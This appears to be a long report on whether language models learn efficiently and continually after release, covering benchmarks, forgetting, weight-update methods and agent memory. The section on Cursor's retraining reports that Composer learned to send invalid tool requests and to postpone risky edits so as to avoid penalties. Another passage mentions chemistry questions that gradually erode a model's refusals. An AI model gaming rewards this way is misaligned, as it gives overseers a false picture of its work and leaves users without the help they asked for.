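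Slow learning wasn't the only cause of the very low early scores. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated five of the public games as strings of text, keeping the logic as close as possible to the original. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five, although its preview version had scored 0.40% on the semi-private games after the April rescoring. People also no longer had an advantage in number of steps. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the public games are easier and some of the spatial logic was lost in the conversion, but they suggest that much of the original difficulty came from the visual format.

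It would also be useful to check when in a game a system starts to need fewer actions. The foundation estimates the fewest actions needed by someone who already knows the rules, and any actions beyond that number in a first attempt are roughly the ones used for exploring. A system that plays close to the minimum from the first move probably recognized the game. One that explores a lot on the first level and very little when the same rules return has learned something while playing.

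The human testers had relevant experience too, since many had presumably played video games and all had spent decades handling objects. The scores suggest that Astra, with whatever practice it had, needs fewer actions in these games than ordinary people with the experience they had, but they don't show which would learn faster from the same starting point.

In a statement that OpenAI published at the launch, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, praised how efficiently Astra learns to solve new environments. But the foundation says it is "not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The benchmark's games are short and closed-ended, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Each game also starts afresh, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a system improves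 over a series of jobs.

### The teenager and the car

LeCun confuses the same two quantities in his driving example. The teenager's 20 hours are practice by someone who can already learn, whereas the car's millions of simulated hours are the data used to build the automated driver.

A fairer comparison would count all the experience that the teenager and the driving system have each had. By January 2020, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven about 20 million miles on public roads, and that October it opened a service with no safety driver to the public in part of the Phoenix area. At an assumed 25 miles an hour, 20 million miles takes 800,000 hours, or 40,000 times the teenager's 20 hours of driving practice. But a 17-year-old who has been awake for 16 hours a day has had about 99,000 waking hours, and counting all of them reduces the ratio to about eight.

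Waymo had also driven more than 10 billion miles in simulation. At the same speed, driving that far would take about 4,000 times the teenager's waking life. Any single ratio is rough, because nobody has a good way to convert simulated miles into real ones and most of a teenager's waking hours have nothing to do with roads.

Newer figures don't settle how quickly a system can learn to drive. Waymo said in February 2026 that its cars had covered nearly 200 million miles without a driver, but the cars could already drive themselves before they covered those miles. Nvidia trained Alpamayo, a driving model it released in January 2026, on about 80,000 hours of driving video, which is less time than a teenager has spent awake. However, Alpamayo started from a model already trained on a lot of other data, and Nvidia released it for research, not for driving without supervision.

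Human learners and self-driving cars also reach different standards. Twenty hours is optimistic even for a basic licence. Britain's driving agency puts the average at 45 hours of lessons plus 22 of private practice. American drivers aged 16 to 19 have nearly three times as many fatal crashes per mile as older drivers. Waymo reports that its cars have about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers in the areas where it operates. The company is judging its own cars, but they are clearly better than a beginner in those areas. LeCun's 2022 remark that self-driving cars couldn't drive properly is therefore out of date there, but his point about how much data they need still holds.

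His example would be stronger as a test of finished models. A general-purpose model that had never trained on driving would get 20 hours at the wheel, or even 67, and then take a driving test. No company has publicly shown a model that can pass under those conditions. The human learner's 17 years of experience don't make the test unfair to the model, because it has had its own enormous amount of training and can use any of it.

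### The form in which the claim survives

As of December 2026, the claim that a finished model needs more attempts than a person to learn something new is *overtaken* for short, turn-based puzzle games. This applies when the model has a harness that preserves its reasoning and is compared with the median first-time player who completes a level. Earlier practice may explain part of the result, but the claim was about how many attempts a model needs once it is finished, which includes any practice it has already had.

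The broader claim about sample efficiency holds in a weaker form. Building these systems still takes far more text than a person ever receives, and no general-purpose model has learned to drive from the hours of practice a teenager gets. Models may also need more attempts than people at puzzles their developers didn't anticipate. The results on Witness suggest this, but they come from one private benchmark, so the question remains open. A better test would compare models with first-time human players on a new kind of game whose format stays secret until the models have finished training. If models again matched people's action counts, earlier practice would be a much less convincing explanation.

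## Why deployed models keep fixed weights

GPT-6 Astra can work out the rules of a puzzle game while playing it, but its weights don't change. Developers keep the weights fixed partly because learning new things damages what a model has already learned, and partly because a fixed model is easier to test and cheaper to run.

### How learning one thing damages another

Many of a network's weights contribute to several abilities at once, so a change that improves one answer also alters others. Training calculates a gradient, which measures how a slight increase in each weight would change the error, and then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. This calculation doesn't protect performance on an earlier task unless the current training data includes examples of it.

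A network with two weights is enough to show the effect. Suppose it predicts a café bill:

bill = w₁ × coffees + w₂ × sandwiches

Task A is a single example, a coffee and a sandwich for 10 euros. Starting from zero, training raises both weights equally and stops at 5 and 5. The total is right, although neither price is. Task B is a coffee alone for 2 euros. To reduce the squared error, training applies this rule:

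new weight = old weight − learning rate × (prediction − correct bill) × number of items

With a learning rate of 0.5, the first update lowers the coffee weight from 5 to 5 − 0.5 × (5 − 2) × 1 = 3.5. The sandwich weight doesn't change because task B contains no sandwich.

| Stage | Coffee weight | Sandwich weight | Task B prediction (correct: 2) | Task A prediction (correct: 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
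| After learning task A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| One update on task B | 3.5 | 5 | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| Two updates | 2.75 | 5 | 2.75 | 7.75 |
| Many updates | 2 | 5 | 2 | 7 |

After learning the price of coffee, the network gets the old bill wrong by 3 euros. It could have fit both tasks, since weights of 2 and 8 get both bills right. But once training moved on to task B, it no longer used the error from task A, which would have pushed the sandwich weight up. Training that alternates between the two bills does reach 2 and 8.

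*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) credits Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen with showing in 1989 that training a network on new material can erase what it learned earlier, an effect they called catastrophic interference. Researchers first saw it in tiny networks, but Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that it is just as hard to avoid in modern language models.

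How much a modern model forgets depends heavily on its training examples. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a model with 4 billion weights twenty invented facts, one after another, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then asked about the first nineteen facts, including questions that required some reasoning, such as whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen. The model answered 1% of the questions correctly when training had repeated each fact in two fixed formats, and 46% when training had used 24 varied examples per fact. The original model answered 91% correctly when given the fact in its prompt, though under more lenient grading.

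Whether the model retained a fact depended mostly on how the researchers taught later facts, and hardly at all on how they taught the original one. After ten more facts, the model correctly answered 8% to 9% of questions about the original if the later training was repetitive, and 44% to 48% if it was varied. Some of the lost knowledge also remained. When a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, it typically kept 69% of the increase in log-probability that training had given the sentence stating that fact.

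### Reasons to release one version

Companies would have good reasons to keep weights fixed even if somebody solved forgetting. One is that safety tests apply to the exact version tested. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of learning after release is losing this certification, because every benchmark report and safety review refers to one particular set of weights.

Small updates can have odd side effects. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, mentions a model that talked about goblins more often because developers had rewarded it for a "Nerdy" conversational style. More seriously, training models on narrow kinds of bad behaviour has made them misbehave in unrelated areas. Ideally, testers would retest a system after every update, but the researchers consider this infeasible when the system changes often and differently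 for each user.

Models with fixed weights are also cheaper to run. A server can batch many people's requests together because they all use the same weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a 2026 forum post, explains that giving each user separate weights would prevent this. It would also take more storage. A model with a trillion weights, which is one estimate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, needs about a terabyte at one byte per weight, so private copies for a million users would need a million terabytes. Storing only each user's changes would save space, but the requests still wouldn't all use the same weights.

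A single model that learns from everybody creates a privacy problem. Details from one user's medical letter could turn up in an answer to somebody else. Deleting them would be difficult, because a network spreads what it learns over many weights. The traces that O'Neill and colleagues found add to this difficulty, because a model's failure to answer questions about a fact doesn't prove that the fact is gone.

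A shared model would also learn from people who want to corrupt it. Transformer points out that hostile users could easily teach such a model to be racist. Pacchiardi and colleagues imagine a subtler attack, a series of harmless-looking chemistry questions that gradually weakens the model's refusals.

These reasons for not updating a model would apply even to a network that learned perfectly. So the fact that companies release models with fixed weights is only weak evidence that language models can't learn continually. Tests of methods for updating models are better evidence of whether they can.

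### What the updating methods can do

The simplest remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes old training examples with new ones. Training can still change every weight, but errors on the old examples counteract changes that would cause forgetting. Lin and colleagues accept that replay works but consider it wasteful, because the more a model has learned, the more old examples it has to repeat. Replaying one old example for each new one doubles the amount of training, and replaying everything would mean training on trillions of tokens again. Lin and colleagues didn't include replay in their comparison, so their results don't show how much forgetting it would have prevented.

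Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small added module. If W is a layer's grid of weights, LoRA adds the product of two much thinner grids:

W′ = W + BA

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, B might be 4,096 by 16 and A 16 by 4,096. Training then adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. Removing the module restores the original model, but the module can interfere with old abilities while it is active.

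*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) compares LoRA with full finetuning, which continues training all the weights. After training on 20 billion tokens of computer code, a model with a large LoRA module scored 0.617 on tests of its older abilities, while a fully finetuned model scored 0.545. After training on mathematical text, their scores were almost equal, at 0.616 and 0.613. LoRA also tends to learn less of the new material, so part of its advantage comes from changing the model less.

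O'Neill and colleagues gave each new fact its own module and trained the modules to use different parts of the layer's input. The overlap between modules fell by more than half, but accuracy on questions that required earlier facts rose only from 44.4% to 46.7%. Overlap therefore probably wasn't the main cause of the remaining forgetting.

Sparse memory updates have caused less forgetting. Lin and colleagues replaced part of one layer with a pool of a million memory slots, of which the model uses only a few for each token. To store a new fact, they change only the 500 slots that the fact activates most often relative to ordinary text. When they taught 1,000 trivia facts to a model with 1.3 billion weights, its score on a separate set of general questions fell by 89% with full finetuning and 71% with LoRA, but by only 11% with sparse updates. The model learned the new facts at least as well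 with sparse updates as with the other two methods.

*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to pretrained models and again reports little forgetting. Full finetuning badly damaged the same models' performance on arithmetic word problems. These results are encouraging, but isolated facts are probably the easiest thing to keep in separate slots. A new employee also learns skills that depend on a lot of general knowledge, and it's less clear that a few slots could hold those.

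Another approach has the model write its own training data. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), a model reads a passage, writes down what follows from it and trains a LoRA module on what it wrote. It then answers questions without the passage, and reinforcement learning rewards writing that leads to better answers. Training on the passage alone raised a 7-billion-weight model's accuracy only from 32.7% to 33.5%. Its own material raised accuracy to 47.0%, or to 43.8% when it learned 200 passages together. But when passages arrived one at a time, its accuracy on earlier ones gradually declined. The method is also slow, because testing each piece of self-written training material takes 30 to 45 seconds.

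A second model can do the writing instead. Inc. Russia reported in November 2026 on Synapse, a method from the Georgia Institute of Technology that turns new events into articles, questions and examples of good and bad answers. The researchers tested it on invented events set between 2030 and 2035. Google's open model Gemma 3 answered 79% of the questions correctly with Synapse, compared with 54% with a rival method. Updated models were sometimes worse than a database search at giving exact figures, such as a hurricane's wind speed. The researchers haven't yet tested Synapse on a continuous stream of real news.

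Test-time training changes weights while the model is reading. After each token, the model takes one gradient step to reduce its error in predicting that token:

W_t = W_(t−1) − η∇ℓ_t(W_(t−1))

W_t is the weights after token t, η is the learning rate and ∇ℓ_t is the gradient of the prediction error. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) uses this rule to help a model remember the text it is reading. The method resembles continual learning, except that the model loses the knowledge once the text is gone. For this reason, *Nested Learning* (2025), by researchers at Google, classes test-time training as a form of in-context learning.

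Even temporary weight changes can help a lot. Zweiger and colleagues briefly trained a model with 1 billion weights on the examples that came with each grid puzzle. The model solved none of the puzzles when it only had the examples in its context window. After it learned to choose its own training settings, its success rate was 72.5%. However, there were only eight test puzzles, and the researchers picked ones that this kind of training could solve. The model started each puzzle from the same weights, so training on one puzzle couldn't improve or damage its performance on another.

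Google's Titans keeps the main network frozen and updates a small memory network whenever the text is surprising. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports that, after finetuning, Titans stayed over 90% accurate at combining facts scattered through a million tokens. The largest version had 760 million weights, tiny by current standards.

Nested Learning, from the same group, gives different blocks of weights different update schedules. One block might change every few hundred tokens and another every few hundred thousand. If new text overwrites something in a fast block, a slower block may still contain it and can help restore it. In one experiment, a model had to learn to translate two languages with few speakers, Manchu and then Kalamang. With ordinary in-context learning, the model lost much of the first language when it learned the second. With three update speeds, it did almost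 as well as when it had only one language to learn.

Google has tried this on models with up to 8 billion weights. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the researchers were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". That seems a little harsh, because retaining two languages is a harder test than retaining a list of facts. But Google hasn't shown that such a model can keep learning new skills in real work, the ability critics say is missing.

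### Retraining from what users do

Companies that want their models to learn from use mostly collect data, retrain the model themselves and release a new version. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, does this unusually fast, in a cycle of about five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process, which the company announced in March 2026 for its programming model Composer, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people using the current version and turns their reactions into rewards. It then updates the weights, tests the updated model for new faults and releases it if the results are good.

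Cursor compared retrained versions of Composer 1.5 with the existing one on real users. The retrained versions' edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The gains are modest, and the figures are Cursor's own. Cursor also gets an unusual amount of feedback. It says its older model for suggesting a programmer's next edit handles over 400 million requests a day.

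Learning from users also produced behavior that nobody intended. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer had sent an invalid request to a tool. Composer then learned to send invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a penalty. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, since it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed both problems by changing how it calculated the rewards. A model that updated itself without supervision could have kept learning this kind of behavior.

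Trajectory, a start-up founded in about 2025, sells retraining to other companies. It retrains an open model, whose weights anyone can download, on feedback from the customer's application. One early customer was Decagon, which makes customer-service assistants. Infobae's *La nueva apuesta de exinvestigadores de Apple y Google* (2026) explains that Trajectory looks at conversations the assistant had to pass to a human and uses them to prevent similar failures.

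Al Jazeera's *ذكاء اصطناعي يتعلم من أخطائه يوميا.. رهان وادي السيليكون الجديد* reports that this kind of retraining is harder in fields that, unlike programming, have no clear standard of success. Trajectory addresses this by letting lawyers, doctors and other specialists define what counts as good work. UA.News' *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round* reports that investors valued the company at $300 million, and that the legal AI company Harvey and the finance AI company Rogo use its platform. The claim that retraining brings Harvey's and Rogo's systems closer to the level of experienced professionals comes from Trajectory, which sells the platform.

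### Batch retraining and learning on the job

If a programmer corrects Composer at ten in the morning, Cursor will still be running the same weights at five past ten, so the model may repeat the mistake in a new session without notes. The correction joins billions of tokens from other users and may or may not affect the version Cursor releases that afternoon. An employee could apply the correction straight away and remember it the next day.

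Pacchiardi and colleagues make a similar distinction. They focus on systems that adapt continuously and on their own, so they exclude new releases from a developer and finetuning that a user sets up once.

Cursor's five-hour retraining cycle is already shorter than a working day, but an even shorter one wouldn't necessarily give Composer an equivalent of the brain's fast learning process. Transformer describes the hippocampus as storing new memories quickly while the neocortex changes gradually. Cursor's retraining could be compared to the neocortex, but Composer's weights have no equivalent of the hippocampus. Jackson and colleagues say that their feedback is noisy and that training needs large batches to make progress. To learn on the job, a model would have to improve reliably after one correction, so sample efficiency is still a problem.

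In a November 2026 preprint, researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and five other universities came closer to a model that changes itself. They let an open model with 27 billion weights edit its own weights directly, without any training. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that the best edit raised the model's accuracy on new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. In five of the eight sessions reported for the second protocol, the model withdrew its edit. Each session started from the original weights, so the improvements didn't accumulate.

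As of December 2026, no frontier product appears to update its weights as it works, although companies don't disclose everything about how their systems run. The claim that language models learn nothing lasting after release therefore *holds* for the weights of a single released version, which don't retain corrections as an employee would. It doesn't hold for a product that its maker keeps retraining, such as Composer, whose users can influence its weights several times a day. It also doesn't cover the notes an agent may save between sessions, which could make up for some of what the weights don't learn.

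## Testing whether an agent improves with experience

Notes saved between sessions make up for fixed weights only if they help an agent do its next job better. Patel doubted that such notes would be enough. He argued in his June 2025 essay *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* that language models are hard to use as employees because they don't get better with practice. He had spent about a hundred hours building small tools with them for his podcast, such as one that tidied transcripts, and rated the results five out of ten. A human assistant who started at that level would improve over the following months, but with a model he could only keep rewriting the instructions.

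Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and writing down what went wrong for the next pupil, who has never played. Nobody learns the saxophone that way, however good the notes are. He gave AI a 50% chance of learning on the job as easily as a person by 2032.

Two people at Anthropic expected faster progress. Sholto Douglas, a researcher, predicted around the end of 2025 that continual learning would be solved in a satisfying way during 2026. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told Patel in February 2026 that there was a good chance of solving it within a year or two. He also thought a lot of work might not require it, because models learn so much in pretraining and can take in a very long context. Anthropic would profit if they were right, and neither man specified a test that would show the problem was solved.

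### How an agent with fixed weights carries experience forward

Whatever an agent learns after release has to be stored outside the weights and retrieved when needed. The simplest method is to keep the entire history in the context window and rely on in-context learning. When the history gets too long to fit, the harness has to select parts of it or shorten it.

Suppose an agent that handles refunds for a shop sends one to an expired card, and a colleague corrects it. The agent can add a line to a notes file that the model reads at the start of every session. It can also store the correction in a database of memories, which the harness searches when the next refund request arrives, copying the closest matches into the context window. Or it can save a skill, which is a written procedure or short program, to check the card's expiry date before sending a refund. Finally, the harness can condense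 the history into a summary, as the compaction in the ARC-AGI-3 tests did.

All of these methods can lose the correction. The agent may record the wrong cause, or the search may miss the right memory because the next customer describes the problem differently. But stored text has advantages over weights. A manager can read, correct or delete it, and give a copy to another agent.

### Comparing an agent with its memoryless self

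An agent's score alone doesn't prove that it is learning. The score may rise because the later tasks are easier, or be high because the model was good at the tasks from the start. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests each agent on the same tasks in two ways, with memory kept from one task to the next (stateful) and with a fresh start each time (stateless).

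One of their poker results shows why the stateless run matters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished 120 hands an average of 115 big blinds ahead with a notepad but won 317 with no memory, so the notes seem to have made it play worse. (A big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that open a hand.) Without the stateless run, the notepad result could have been taken as evidence that the agent had worked out its opponents' fixed strategies.

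To compare agents across different kinds of task, Asawa and colleagues calculate a normalized gain:

normalized gain = (stateful reward − stateless reward) / (maximum reward − stateless reward)

The rewards are averages per task. The fraction is the improvement from memory divided by the most the agent could have improved. An agent that goes from 0.2 to 0.6 gets the same 50% as one that goes from 0.9 to 0.95, so a strong agent isn't penalized for having little room to improve.

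In one of the benchmark's domains, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for one group of products and in dollars for the others. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer after q queries earns 1 − q/15, and a wrong answer earns nothing, so a correct answer after three queries is worth 0.8. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.551 with its memory and 0.205 without it:

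(0.551 − 0.205) / (1 − 0.205) = 0.346 / 0.795 ≈ 0.44

The agent therefore achieved about 44% of the possible improvement. This figure slightly understates its progress, because the maximum of 1 requires a correct answer with no queries. Even somebody who knew the database thoroughly would need a query to count the verified purchases. If the maximum were 14/15, which allows one query per question, the agent would have achieved 48% of the possible improvement.

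### Small gains, and little help from memory systems

Besides poker and the database, the benchmark covers fixing bugs in two Python projects, monitoring a radio band, forecasting furniture sales and estimating survival from a fictional disease. Each domain has regularities that an agent can discover only by working in it, such as which radio channels exist, including those that are currently silent. Two or three experts in each field reviewed the tasks to check that they were realistic and that experience should help. Conditions also change. Halfway through the database questions, for example, some tables and columns change, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

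These are some of the results from June 2026, averaged over the six domains:

| Method | Model | Normalized gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0 (retrieved memories) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
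| ACE (a playbook of lessons) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Keeping the history in the context window produced the largest gain, 25.4%. Asawa and colleagues conclude that this plain in-context learning beats systems designed to manage memory. Their conclusion clearly holds for the notepad and for ACE, which cost more than three times as much as keeping the history and gained less than half as much. But Mem0 tied with plain in-context learning when both used GPT-5.4, and the margins of error are too wide to be sure of the order of the top four.

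Keeping a full history probably works well because nobody has to decide in advance which details will matter. This is some evidence for Amodei's view that a long context could provide much of what continual learning would. However, the longest sequence in the benchmark is 120 poker hands, and most are much shorter. An employee's first month produces far more material, and an agent would have to omit or condense most of it.

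Results also varied widely between domains, which the average doesn't show. Claude Code achieved 65% of the possible improvement in sales forecasting, where it could keep and reuse programs it had written. In the disease task, agents had to combine five studies that used different variables and biased patient samples, and almost none learned anything useful. Stronger models didn't reliably learn more. Gemini 3 Flash gained 16.4% with a full history, compared with 6.2% for the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

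Asawa and colleagues didn't test people, so we can't tell from the 25.4% gain how far the agents fall short of a new employee. They also didn't test any method that updates weights.

### A harder exam that doesn't isolate learning

A larger benchmark followed in October 2026. *Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes 120 tasks written by more than 50 professionals in fields such as finance, healthcare and engineering. Each task has five levels, making 600 in total, and an agent must pass each level to reach the next. In one task, the agent first works out which bug fixes affect a company's older chip design. By the fifth level, it is writing notices to customers about the bugs it has confirmed.

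The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and completed 28 of the 120 tasks (23.3%). It could revise its work once per level after being told which broad category of requirement it had failed. With only one submission per level, it passed 42.2% of the levels and completed 20% of the tasks.

These scores mix ability with learning. An agent that learned nothing but had a 75% chance of passing any level it reached would complete 24% of the tasks (0.75^5) and pass 46% of the levels, counting the ones it never reached as failures. Both numbers are very close to Opus 5's real results. Opus 5 may still have learned something, because later levels have about twice as many requirements as the first, and a steady pass rate on harder work could itself be a sign of learning. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the value of knowledge kept between tasks would take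 a matched run in which the agent's memory was reset before each task.

The marking is also strict, because a submission has to meet every requirement, and there are about 27 per level on average. The AI grader agreed with human graders on 96.9% of individual requirements. If its errors were independent, it would mark all 27 correctly only about 42% of the time. Errors probably cluster, so the real figure should be higher, but one wrong mark can still end an agent's progress on a task.

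The exam provides better evidence that the harness matters. Zhao and colleagues ran the same six models in two harnesses. With one revision allowed, the models passed an average of 28.2% of levels in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. But the harnesses differ in more than how they handle memory, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from better use of experience.

### Agents that did improve

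In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) make the most striking claim of success. They work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the memory system they tested. Their agents handled each of 97 simulated requests from bank customers four times. Even the agents without memory could search about 700 policy documents, so the baseline was reasonably well equipped.

After each conversation, an agent with memory wrote down a rule in the form "when this happens, do that". In one version of the experiment, it received only the outcome, success or failure. In another, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. Mistral Large, an open model, succeeded in 6.4% of conversations without memory, 10.3% when it received only the outcome and 17.0% when it also received corrections. The researchers report the rise from 6.4% to 17.0% as a 2.6-fold gain. Claude Sonnet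 5 improved from 24.8% to 39.7% with corrections, a 1.6-fold gain.

The agents had seen the questions and answers before, which is an obvious objection to the result. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer's words varied each time and that the rules also helped a different model. Mistral Large scored 28.9% with the rules that Sonnet 5 had saved, which was better than it did with its own. Those are good reasons to think the memory contained more than a transcript of the right answers.

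However, their data suggest that the rules did little for unfamiliar requests. The agents went through all 97 requests once before repeating any, so by the end of the first round they had saved rules from almost all the others. Yet in the first round Mistral Large solved 9 requests with corrections and 6 without memory, a difference that could easily be chance. Sonnet 5 solved 26 with corrections and 22 without memory. The researchers think the requests were too different from each other for lessons to carry over. Learning was incomplete even on repeated requests. By the fourth round, Mistral Large still failed 74 of the 97, although it had received the correct actions after every earlier failure.

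Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which agents had to use their experience on new tasks. *Holding a Steady Course* (Fan, Steenhoek and colleagues, 2026) used 166 tasks in 20 families, each containing related tasks of increasing difficulty. The paper's system, KEEL, saves skills from successes and lessons from failures. It also tracks the evidence for each claim in a saved skill. A claim gains support if it helps on a later task, and KEEL hides it from the agent if a later result contradicts it.

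With KEEL, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 65.7% of the tasks, compared with 44.0% when it kept nothing between tasks. The advantage appeared from the second task in each family, as we would expect if it came from experience. GPT-5.6 Sol improved less, from 59.6% to 65.7%. The much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 37.3% to 28.9%, perhaps because it couldn't analyse its own attempts well enough to write reliable lessons. KEEL also raised the cost of running Opus 4.6 from about $0.19 to $0.80 per task. And KEEL depends on detailed automatic checks of each attempt, which most office work doesn't have.

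### A faster start on research problems

In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested five agents on more open-ended work. The agents worked through series of three to five related machine-learning problems, such as forecasting traffic or electricity use, usually with 30 minutes for each problem. One copy of each agent kept its session and files throughout a series, while another started from scratch on every problem.

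The researchers scored each agent by the quality of its best solution so far, averaged over the 30 minutes. An agent that finds a solution worth 80 points after six minutes and never improves on it averages 64, while one that takes 15 minutes to find the same solution averages 40. Experience raised all five agents' scores, by between 3.0 points for GPT-5.4 and 21.3 for Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

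Experience hardly improved the agents' final solutions. After a quarter of the time, agents with experience led those without it by an average of 24.0 points, but by the deadline their lead had shrunk to 1.2. Sonnet 4.6 was the only agent whose final results improved much, by 7.6 points. The other four changed by less than a point, and the two strongest, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did slightly worse. Most of the benefit came from producing a first working solution sooner or starting with a better one. After adjusting for that head start, Qin and colleagues found that experience didn't make any of the agents better at improving a solution.

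This is a bit like an employee who knows where everything is kept but hasn't become better at the work. Knowing where things are does help when time is short. A further test, on one series of energy problems, casts some doubt on what the agents learned. The researchers gave fresh agents written lessons from either related or unrelated problems. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both kinds of lesson improved the final results by a similar amount compared with no lessons, so it seems to have mattered little whether the lessons were relevant.

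Most of the comparisons in this study come from a single pair of runs, so the smaller differences may be noise. Agents also had only 30 minutes for each problem, which left them little time to apply a lesson, find that it was wrong and try something else.

### Why experience sometimes makes an agent worse

Asawa and colleagues report that agents often formed a wrong belief about the database in the first few questions and kept it even after feedback that their answers were wrong. Saving the belief in a note can make this worse, because the agent rereads the note at the start of each task. The change halfway through the database questions creates a similar problem, since it makes previously correct notes misleading.

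Agents also make the opposite mistake and overreact to the latest result. In the furniture task, one agent concluded that it had overestimated sales of a king-size bed frame in New York, so it forecast almost no growth for the next five years. A year later, it concluded that it had underestimated them and forecast growth of about 16% a year. Its overall scores in those two rounds were 0.945 and 0.936, so neither round had gone badly. A human analyst with several years of sales figures would probably have adjusted the forecast only slightly.

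Sometimes an agent has useful information in memory but doesn't apply it. In the disease task, one agent had seen earlier studies that measured family history and cognitive test scores. The fifteenth dataset didn't include those variables, so the agent concluded that the patient groups defined by them belonged to another study and gave all 28 of those groups the same survival estimates. Its reward was close to zero.

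Qin and colleagues found agents applying old lessons too broadly, which narrowed their search to methods that didn't suit the new problem. Other agents found a good solution early and then replaced it with one that fitted the development data better but did worse on the hidden test. Keeping more notes wouldn't prevent either mistake. Testing saved claims and hiding the ones that fail, as KEEL does, is more promising, but it works only where the claims can be tested reliably.

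### A weaker claim, and a forecast to settle it

The experiments with bank customers and with KEEL scored each attempt as a success or a failure. In that case, the maximum reward is 1 and the normalized gain is the same as the share of failures that memory eliminates. This makes the results easier to compare:

| Study | Model | Success without memory | Success with memory | Change in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
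| Tablan and colleagues | Mistral Large | 6.4% | 17.0% | −11% |
| Tablan and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | 39.7% | −20% |
| Fan and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.0% | 65.7% | −39% |
| Fan and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% | 65.7% | −15% |
| Fan and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.3% | 28.9% | +13% |

The 2.6-fold gain is much less impressive in this form because Mistral Large's success rate started so low that it still failed most of the time. The rows for Tablan and colleagues average all four rounds, including the first, when the agents had little or no useful experience. In the fourth round alone, Sonnet 5 solved 48 of the 97 requests and failed the other 49, about a third fewer failures than it averaged without memory.

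As of December 2026, the claim that language models learn nothing lasting after release *holds in a weaker form* when the agent can use a harness with memory. Opus 4.6 clearly did better on new tasks after working on earlier ones, so "nothing" is wrong. But the improvements are patchy, often depend on unusually clear feedback and can disappear or reverse with a different model. Patel's complaint that agents don't improve like employees still looks right, although none of these studies measured how much a person would improve on the same tasks. Douglas's forecast for 2026 doesn't appear to have come true, at least in any publicly tested system. Amodei's forecast of a year or two runs until early 2028.

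The State of AI Report sets a clearer target with its forecast for 2027 that some agent will halve its failure rate after a month of customer work. KEEL's 39% reduction with Opus 4.6 comes closest, but those tasks were short exercises with automatic checks, and customers explain what went wrong less consistently. A fair test would also need to run a copy of the agent without the month's memories on the same new tasks. Otherwise, an easier batch of work or an improved harness could halve the failure rate even if the agent had learned nothing.

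## Judging robot manipulation outside demonstrations

Many agents that work on a computer are useful from the first day, though they may not improve much with experience. Critics say home robots haven't reached that point. LeCun argues that language models don't understand the physical world, since no machine can match a house cat, let alone a ten-year-old, The Next Web reports. Marcus predicted that humanoids such as Tesla's Optimus and Figure's robots would be "all demo" in 2026. He credited the roboticist Rodney Brooks with the point that getting them to work in people's homes would be very hard.

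Brooks has the most detailed argument of the three. He led a research group at MIT, and his companies have built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Baxter factory robot. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, published in September 2025, he predicted that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. He isn't neutral either, since his current company builds wheeled warehouse robots and he complains that investors ask why it bothers when humanoids are coming.

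### From camera images to movements

Most of the robots in this debate run on vision-language-action models. Developers usually build such a model by taking a language model that also accepts images and training it on recordings of robots at work. Google introduced the approach in 2023 with RT-2, which learned from 130,000 robot demonstrations, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*.

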